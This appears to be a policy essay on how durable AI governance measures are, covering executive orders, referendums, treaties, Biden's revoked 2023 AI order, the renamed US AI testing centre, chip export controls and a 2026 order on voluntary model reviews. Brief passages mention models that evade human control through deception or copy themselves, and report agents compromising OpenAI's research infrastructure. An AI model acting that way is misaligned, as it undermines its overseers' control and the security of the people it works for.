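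The policies that failed matter for AI because the coverage formula ignores whether a similar law would have passed later. Many of the rejected policies did pass in the following years or decades, so over a century only about half of the survival of the policies that passed is due to the original vote. If the critical period is close, there is less time for a second attempt, so less of a new law's coverage has to be deducted. Someone with short timelines can therefore count nearly all of that coverage as a gain from passing the law.

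Freitas-Groff argues that these results persist because a policy's salience, the attention it gets from voters and politicians, declines after the vote. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. After that, few people care enough to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed, whatever they would now prefer. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies built their own support. *Persistent unilateral action* sets out a formal model in which executive action does build support, by strengthening a weak interest group and so softening opposition to the policy. An AI order could do this by, say, creating an industry of outside evaluators, but this kind of effect does not explain why the results of state referendums lasted.

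He also collected a smaller sample of congressional legislation, which showed a similar pattern, except that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. The same was largely true of taxes, perhaps because legislators can compromise on a rate or a detail, while voters in a referendum can only say yes or no. If the weaker version would have done most of the good, the referendum figures overstate the value of the original victory.

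Based on these results, Freitas-Groff puts the average gain from winning a policy campaign at 100 years or more. Organisations that estimate the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns had typically assumed that a win keeps a policy in place for about five extra years, or brings it forward by about five, which Freitas-Groff thinks is too low by more than a factor of ten. One critic replied that organisations might choose a short period to allow for policies that stop mattering while still in force. Freitas-Groff agreed that this should be considered but would still use 50 to 100 years for most issues.

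For AI policy, the choice between 50 and 100 years makes little difference, since most of the forecasts put the decisive events within a few decades. Freitas-Groff gave transformative AI as an example of something that could make a policy unimportant before anyone repealed it.

### Federal laws and programmes

Laws look less permanent in studies of how soon Congress amends them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant laws written by strong, unified coalitions went longer without amendment than those written by diverse ones. According to the project report on their follow-up work, available on the research grant database Grantome, Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government.

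This seems to contradict Watney's advice to build bipartisan coalitions, and it is the reverse of what Thrower found for executive orders. Part of the explanation may be that Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A bipartisan AI statute might need to be amended early because its sponsors settled their differences with vague wording, but still keep its main duties. Maltzman and Shipan's results therefore can't be used as a repeal rate. They are better evidence about whether the original bargain will last, which matters most to sponsors who made concessions to get it.

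A law that looks temporary may also be less effective while it is in force. The same project report points out that companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to repeal or revise. For instance, a frontier developer might put off building a testing team if it expected the testing requirement to be gone in two years.

Federal programmes end more often than people used to assume. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress commonly restructured or terminated them, and argued that this was most likely when its party make-up had changed greatly since it created the programme. The study covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 (University of Chicago, *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*). Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

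The contrast with the state referendums is smaller than it looks. Opponents can end most programmes by leaving them out of the yearly budget, while a legal duty on companies stays in place until somebody repeals it. An AI statute would usually include both a duty to test models and an agency to enforce it, and the agency is easier to remove.

*Political Learning from Rare Events*, a study of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, argues that politicians close an agency only after they have learned what it does. This contradicts the older view that the risk of termination simply falls with age. A new AI agency might therefore be fairly safe at first, and in more danger once its work had drawn opposition.

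### Treaties and executive agreements

The United States can make a binding agreement with another country as a treaty, which needs two thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement. Some executive agreements need a simple majority in both chambers of Congress, and others rest on the president's own powers. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements lasted, using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012. Only 5% were treaties. Overall, 20% of the agreements went out of force. Nyarko observed them in force for an average of 15.3 years, so about 1.3% ended each year.

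Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. By Nyarko's estimates, a typical agreement had about a 15% chance of breaking down within 30 years if it was a treaty and a 40% to 50% chance if it was an executive agreement, or roughly 0.5% and 2% a year. The gap remained after Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and the balance of parties in the Senate.

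Nyarko's explanation is that persuading two thirds of the Senate takes a lot of effort, so a president who does it is showing serious commitment. The gap was slightly wider when the president had less support in the Senate, as this theory predicts, but Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary. If the theory is right and treaties last because presidents reserve them for promises they already mean to keep, then putting a half-hearted AI agreement into treaty form would not make it last as long as the average treaty.

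The measure of durability is also indirect. In a reply to the study, Koremenos (2019) describes how long a treaty stays listed in the government's *Treaties in Force* series as a proxy for durability. An agreement can stay listed while governments ignore it, just as an executive order can remain in force after agencies have stopped acting on it.

### Rough annual rates

The table converts these findings into annual rates, on the simplifying assumption that the risk is the same every year.

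| Policy | What happened | Rough annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, average | 11% revoked in the next full presidential term | 3% |
| Executive order that needs continued enforcement, when control of both the presidency and Congress passes to the other party | 28% revoked in the next full term | 8% |
| State policy that narrowly passed a referendum | Just under 80% in place after 100 years | 0.2% |
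| Executive agreement with another country | 40% to 50% out of force within 30 years | 2% |
| Treaty | About 15% out of force within 30 years | 0.5% |

The repeal rates for orders matter more to the comparison than those for statutes. Suppose a federal statute has a repeal rate of 1%, which is higher than the rate for state policies to allow for Congress's worse record. Under the coverage formula, with the lead times assumed earlier, an order with a 20% repeal rate is equal to the statute at a median AI timeline of about three years. That timeline rises to about five years if the order's rate is 8%, and to about nine and a half if it is 3%. An AI order that was only as vulnerable as the average order would therefore be the better choice for many people who don't think of their timelines as short.

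### Why AI policy may be less durable

AI orders are probably more vulnerable than average. Most of the orders behind the 3% figure dealt with matters few voters had heard of, and even the 8% group includes many routine delegations of authority. Orders that signal a president's party loyalties are much less likely to last. Reagan barred US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, and the incoming president reversed the policy at every change of party from 1993 to 2021. Biden's 2023 AI order had about an 80% chance of surviving the next term, according to Lowande and Poznansky's simplest model, but Trump revoked it after fifteen months. One failure doesn't refute an 80% forecast, but their data end in January 2021 and miss the two latest changes of party. For an AI order closely identified with one party, 20% a year looks more realistic than 3%.

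Laws on AI may also be less persistent than the state policies, because attention to the issue may not fade as it usually does. Attention to AI is rising as the systems become more capable and affect more people. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent if they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, had received more news coverage before it, or directly affected more people. The effect was modest, and his estimates of how much a policy mattered did not predict persistence. This is a reason to assume a somewhat higher repeal rate for an AI statute, perhaps the 3% used in the illustration, but the referendum evidence does not support a rate as high as that of a partisan executive order.

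Rising attention would also make an AI bill that fails this year more likely than most failed bills to come back. A defeat would therefore set its supporters back less than one would expect from the referendum record, as long as the critical period leaves them time to try again.

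## Biden's 2023 AI order, revoked after fifteen months

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to the Cato Institute, it was the most comprehensive US policy on AI at the time. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records it as item (ggg) in the long list of revocations in Trump's order. Biden's order is a clear example of a quick policy because it placed duties on companies within three months and a later president ended them with one signature.

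### What companies had to report

The order's main duty concerned "dual-use foundation models", which *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could seriously threaten security. Its examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

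A company can't know before training whether a model will be that capable, so the order used the amount of computation as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about a fifth of the higher figure, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

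Developers had to tell the government about training under way or planned, and about how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, including any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. The duty began before release, so it also covered models that a company might only use internally, which could be the most dangerous ones in the critical period. But developers didn't need permission to train or release a model, and the reporting duty gave Commerce no power to stop a model that had tested badly.

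The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prepare industry to supply the national defence. It allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industrial base. Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of weapons and cyber defences would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know how many companies were developing them, how reliable the models were and how well they were protected. The Act gave the order a power over private companies that most executive orders lack, but only the power to require information.

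### A survey in 88 days and a rule that never came

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the signing, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Those 88 days are half the lead time assumed for the illustrative order, but they exclude the months the White House spent drafting the text.

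The White House said in July 2024 that other agencies had also finished on time every task due in the first 270 days. Many of those tasks required only a plan, a report or a draft. For example, the order gave Commerce 90 days to propose rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models, but set no deadline for final rules. Guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models had reached only its second public draft by January 2025.

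Reporting was supposed to be continuous, which a single survey could not achieve. On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the bureau proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their activity and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but applied only to clusters networked at 300 gigabits a second or faster. The order's interim threshold for network speed had been 100 gigabits a second.

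Public comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau did not issue a final rule in the 101 days before Trump took office, and a tracking site's entry for the rule still listed none in February 2026.

Finishing the rule in December 2024 might not have helped much, because the Republican majorities that took over Congress in January could have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act. To avoid that risk, the bureau would have had to finish by about August 2024, a month before it published its draft.

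### What ended with the order

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, which was the reason for the proposed rule. It left in place the Defense Production Act and the older executive order that delegates the Act's information-gathering powers to Commerce. The department could therefore have continued surveying AI companies, but was no longer required to.

Agencies' existing work did not lapse automatically either. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order telling officials to review all the "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Officials therefore had to judge each piece of guidance on its own merits and drop, rewrite or keep it. The government also kept the survey answers, but they described companies' plans as of early 2024 and were soon out of date.

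The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the order itself. California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses the same threshold to define which models it covers.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute at an international summit in Britain. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to write guidance on testing under the order. The institute did much of that work, but the order had not created it, so revoking the order did not close it. An unofficial wiki page, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, gives a first budget of $10 million and an outside consortium of more than 280 organisations. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and NIST lists a test of an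 unreleased model that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI. Three were spreading AI through the economy, helping American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. The other two were about security, and none of the five mentioned keeping AI systems under human control.

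By mid-October 2026 the centre's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The technology it deals with is the same, but *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page limits the centre's testing to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also tasks the centre with guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

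The centre still gained testing agreements after the revocation. By early May 2026 it had signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these agreements cover tests before and after release, and that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to suit the commerce secretary's directives. All the agreements are voluntary.

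The centre has had more trouble with money and leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it tiny and says staff have left. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and no more than it started with. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would soften the staff's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring more money and influence.

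Other parts of government also acted without the centre in cases besides the June 2026 order. In *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Zhang writes that the centre did not have a leading role when Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models that month. The centre was also not among the agencies named in July for a new clearing house on software vulnerabilities.

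The centre's publications have also changed. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports on the safety of particular models had stopped. The centre has continued to issue guidance. In October it joined the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, in advising organisations on how to handle AI incidents. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft advice for measuring how much a model helps its user do something harmful.

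Scale AI's partnership with the institute shows how long such work takes. The company got the idea from its dealings with the newly created institute, and the two announced a research agreement in February 2025. The first result came twenty months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government now has a test it would not have if the institute had closed along with the order. Developers can't train their models to pass it, because the questions are secret.

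### If the critical period had come in 2024, 2026 or 2028

The reporting duty was in force for 360 days. The table compares the coverage it gave in that period with the coverage someone could reasonably have expected when Biden signed the order in October 2023, given an even chance that the order would survive each change of president. Both columns assume a constant arrival rate and treat everything after January 2029 as one presidency.

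| Median wait, as of October 2023 | Coverage expected at signing | Coverage actually provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 55% | 27% |
| 4 years | 45% | 15% |
| 12 years | 34% | 5% |

In early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, close to the middle row. On that timeline, the order's value looked almost as high as the illustrative statute's 46%. The election then removed two thirds of the order's value.

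If the critical period had begun in 2024, the government would have had a list of the companies training the largest models, their security measures and their test results. This would have helped a president who wanted to act under other powers. But the survey went out in January and the quarterly reports never started, so by autumn the information would have been out of date unless Commerce asked again. The order might therefore have protected people well for only part of the year, even though it was in force throughout.

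Because it had been revoked, the order itself was worth nothing in 2026. OpenAI's two-week pause in July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, shows the loss most clearly. Had the order still been in force, a company subject to it would have had to keep the government informed about how it protected its training runs, whether or not it planned to sell the models. Testing agreements centred on a model's release are a poor substitute for this reporting.

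If the median AI timeline is four years, a repealed order needs to keep only about a tenth of its effect to match the statute. Access to several companies' models might well provide that, but not all of this access can be attributed to the order, since Commerce could have set up the institute without it.

For 2028, much depends on whether the centre lasts. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If Congress passes it, the centre's team, which developed alongside a quick policy, will have durable protection. Without it, a commerce secretary could close the centre as easily as the last one renamed it. The reporting duty might also return, because the survey and the draft rule already exist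 and Commerce needed only 88 days the first time. But Trump, who will be president throughout 2028, would have to change his mind.

### Seeking an order that only one party supports

AI safety advocates were still arguing in 2025 about whether the order had been a mistake. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which drafted AI legislation and lobbied Congress for it, complained that it was careless to seek an order without public Republican support. He thought going around legislators would predictably backfire and achieve little, because a company could report that its model was dangerous and then release it anyway. The country would still have needed further laws, he argued, and acting through the president alone made those harder to pass.

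One person replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to do anything significant soon, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short. They also believed the order had done some good even without follow-up, by drawing attention to safety testing, making it respectable to discuss regulating training as well as release, and giving companies that had to report bad results a reason to avoid them.

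The forecast about Congress was right. Three years after the order, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models or report on them. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, but the bills died when that Congress ended. Lawmakers agreed on narrower questions in 2025. They passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to withhold some federal money from states that regulated AI.

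Green-Lowe was right about how vulnerable the order was to repeal. Republicans promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, and Trump did so six months later. Green-Lowe also said that, even in 2025, the Republican staff he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Obernolte's bill and the centre's survival under Trump both support that view. They also count against his claim that the order would backfire, since two years later a Republican was sponsoring a bill to protect the institution most closely linked to it.

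How much the backfire could have mattered depends on how likely a statute was without the order. With a median AI timeline of four years, a statute with the same contents would have needed a 99% chance of passing to match the order's value. If a proper statute would have done five times as much good, as Green-Lowe's low opinion of the order suggests, it would have needed about a 20% chance. At worst, the order eliminated whatever chance a statute had, so it was worth the political backlash unless a strong law had at least a 20% chance in late 2023. Given what Congress did next, 20% looks too high. The order could still do damage later if a future bill fails because Republicans associate its contents with Biden.

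Following Green-Lowe's advice to find Republican supporters first would have delayed the order. On the table's assumptions, with a four-year median, a three-month delay would have reduced coverage by four percentage points, while raising the order's chance of surviving January 2025 from 50% to 60% would have added six. The delay would therefore have been worthwhile if a few Republican endorsements could have raised the chance of survival that much. That is doubtful, since Trump revoked the order together with dozens of Biden's other orders, but the endorsements might have helped the next bill in Congress.

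## US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a year before Biden signed the AI order that Trump later revoked. The controls have outlasted a change of party, although officials have rewritten parts of them at least once a year. Such rules fall between executive orders and statutes. An agency can write them about as fast as a president can write an order, but under a statute that only Congress can repeal.

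### How Commerce can act within days

The statute behind the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill and President Trump signed. It lets the government require a licence to export particular goods to particular countries, buyers or uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the act, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiration date. The previous law lapsed in 2001, and for most of the next 17 years presidents kept export controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

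The Act also frees the department's Bureau of Industry and Security from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under a section of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the bureau doesn't have to publish a draft rule, take comments or delay the start date, and companies can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a rule in court. The president must notify one committee in each chamber beforehand but doesn't need Congress's consent.

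When companies asked for more time to prepare for the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. For a measure like this, a longer lead time reduces both coverage and the policy's benefit once it applies.

The exemption works in both directions, so the bureau can loosen an export control as quickly as it can tighten one.

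### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October, and the rule took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. Companies now needed a licence to sell China any chip above a set level of performance, and officials would refuse most applications, a policy known as a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, because officials did not want China to replace the banned chips with its own.

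Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, responded with the A800 and H800. These had slower connections between chips, which kept them just within the limits, but were otherwise about as powerful as the banned models. The bureau's second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, covered these chips by changing how performance was measured. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A third rule took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its official publication (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). It extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

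In its last week, the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The rule took effect on publication, but the bureau gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

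The text of the diffusion rule then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied, since some restated older guidance. In May 2026 the bureau had to clarify that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had applied all along, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

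### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. The bureau did not publish a rule for any of these changes.

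In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and weaker chips with a case-by-case review. Sellers had to show, among other things, that China would get no more than half as many of the chips as US customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested them. The bureau skipped public comment under the same exemption it had used to impose the controls quickly.

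Officials can apply a case-by-case policy more strictly or more leniently without changing its text. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Records released by a House committee show licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

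In July, deliveries of the chips were still negligible and under scrutiny from both governments, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

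### Rented chips and the defence bill

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 15 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect four days later. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is US-owned. Officials feared that companies in those countries would pass the chips on.

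The House had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the same loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The executive branch acted only after a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but did not choose the policy. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release.

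Congress may soon put part of the policy into law. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures on China to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 5 December Congress had not passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

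The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. During that time a president could not agree at a summit to allow those sales. But if the ban began now and lasted exactly 18 months, its coverage would be only 41% with a median AI timeline of two years, 23% with four years and 8% with twelve. The illustrative executive order has higher coverage in every case. A statute is durable only if its sponsors also write its restrictions to last, and this one would leave decisions about the H200 to the administration.

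### How long a strict version lasted

The legal framework has been in force for all 1,520 days from 7 October 2022 to 5 December 2026. How long its rules stayed strict during that period depends on the definition of "strict", as the table shows.

| Test of strictness | When the controls met it | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Some licence requirement for advanced AI chips | Throughout | 100% |
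| Presumption of denial for chips as powerful as the H200 | October 2022 to January 2026 | 79% |
| The same, with no legal near-equivalent such as the H800 | November 2023 to January 2026 | 52% |
| The same, with the H20 blocked too | April to July 2025 | 6% |
| Presumption of denial for H200-class chips and a general limit on renting them abroad | Never | 0% |

The third test is the most relevant to AI development, because a Chinese company could train a leading model on H800s but would have struggled to do so on H20s. By that test, a strict version of the controls was in force for about half the period. Slow deliveries, for which Beijing was partly responsible, kept most H200s out of China for several more months.

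One major loosening in a little over three years suggests a repeal rate of about 0.3 a year for the content, though one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At that rate, a new rule that takes half a year to prepare has coverage of 45%, 34% and 16% at median waits of two, four and twelve years, which is worse than the illustrative order. With the 3% repeal rate assumed for a statute, the framework's coverage is 77%, 78% and 64%. This is better than either the order or the statute at every median, because Congress did the slow part of the work in 2018.

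The higher figures are right only if a president would use the powers fully once the critical period began. The rule on rented chips shows that a government can tighten controls within days, but the H200 decision shows that it may choose not to, even when it has the powers and many in Congress are urging restraint.

### Why the framework outlived Biden

Trump had less reason to abandon the chip controls than to revoke Biden's AI order. He had signed the statute that authorized the controls, and many Republicans in Congress wanted them tightened. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by pointing to the Chinese military, whereas Biden's order placed duties on American AI developers.

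The controls were also more useful to Trump in force than repealed. He could offer China the H200 only because the bureau would otherwise have refused to license it, and he could demand a share of Nvidia's revenue for the same reason. Discretion over licensing gave him a reason to keep the framework, but it also let him trade away particular restrictions without repealing anything.

A basis in statute was not enough to protect a rule. The same bureau issued the diffusion rule under the same Act, but the new administration dropped it within four months. Industry and allied governments had protested it, and it had no time to become normal practice. This fits the evidence on executive orders, which are most at risk just after a change of party. The older chip rules had been in force for more than two years by then, and companies had adjusted to them.

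### Controls that help at first and harm later

The coverage calculation treats a policy as equally good whenever the critical period comes, so longer timelines can reduce its value but never make it negative. Chip controls, however, could do harm if timelines are long. In the essay published by Forethought, Ord suggests that by 2035 the controls may well have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. Ord adds that the White House considered this effect when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

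The benefit of export controls comes early. Chinese developers have fewer good chips, so they train smaller models or train them later, which gives American companies or a cautious US government more room to act. Meanwhile, Chinese buyers who would have chosen Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, which use the money to improve their designs and learn from making chips in large numbers. If those firms eventually catch up, China has at least as much computing power as it would have had without the controls, and the United States can no longer threaten to withhold chips.

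A simple model shows how this can reverse the policy's value. Suppose the controls do one unit of good if the critical period begins within *N* years of their introduction, and one unit of harm if it begins later. With a constant arrival rate and a median wait of *m* years, the chance that it begins later is 2^(−*N*/*m*), so

expected value = 1 − 2 × 2^(−*N*/*m*)

If the turning point comes after ten years, in 2032, the controls were worth +0.94 to someone whose median timeline in 2022 was two years, +0.65 at four years and −0.12 at twelve. The break-even median is exactly *N*, which is ten years here. The result is sensitive to the size of the later harm. If that harm is only half as large as the early benefit, the value at a twelve-year median rises to +0.16.

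A policy's value can also turn negative if its harms last longer than its benefits. Lifting the controls would end their benefit quickly, but China would keep the factories and skilled engineers it had acquired in the meantime. Repeatedly tightening and loosening the controls could combine the disadvantages of restricting and allowing sales, because some good chips would get through while Chinese buyers learned that they can't rely on American supply.

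### Whether China is catching up

So far, there is better evidence that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers than that they have caught up. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The licences his bureau approved in the six months from December covered more than four times as many, and an H200 is more powerful than the Huawei chips of that time. If his estimate was roughly right, China was still far from replacing what the controls kept out. But he was defending the controls, and some outside analysts expected Huawei to make many more.

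By August 2026, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia had returned too late, because domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. But domestic firms can dominate a market without producing many chips if their main competitor is absent, even if their customers have much less computing power than they want. Chinese buyers spent $2.4 billion on licensed Nvidia chips in the following months, which suggests that many of them were short of computing power.

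Beijing's conduct is harder to interpret. China admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent only case by case, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By limiting imports of better chips, Beijing is protecting its own industry. The American controls may have convinced it that it needed one, as Ord's argument implies. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would probably have pursued independence without them. In that case the controls are responsible for less of the later harm, perhaps less than half.

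The Bureau of Industry and Security made the main argument for the controls in 2023, in reply to a company that complained they had given China's own suppliers a significant boost. The bureau accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gap, but said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself. On this view, banning chip sales to China creates demand for Chinese chips, but banning sales of chipmaking equipment stops Chinese firms from meeting that demand. The 2024 rule extended this approach to more equipment and to memory.

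That reply is strong for the next few years and weaker for the 2030s. Another commenter predicted that China would develop more advanced chips anyway, though more slowly and at significant cost. The bureau did not dispute the prediction, but answered that advanced weapons needed such chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines, so equipment controls also depend on those two countries' governments, which may change their minds.

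If the critical period is two years away, the limits on selling and renting chips matter most, because a Chinese factory that opens in 2032 will come too late to affect it. If the period is more than ten years away, the equipment controls matter most, because they slow the growth of China's chip industry, which the chip controls encourage. Of the bills now attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act should therefore matter most to people with short timelines, and the Match Act to people with long ones.

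## Trump's 2026 order on voluntary model reviews

Donald Trump is the president who matters to anyone who expects the critical period to begin before his term ends on 20 January 2029. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. No successor can revoke the order until his term ends, but companies are free to ignore it and Trump can rewrite it at any time.

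### What the order asks companies to do

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the work mainly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. It gave them 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for reviews. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only an advisory role.

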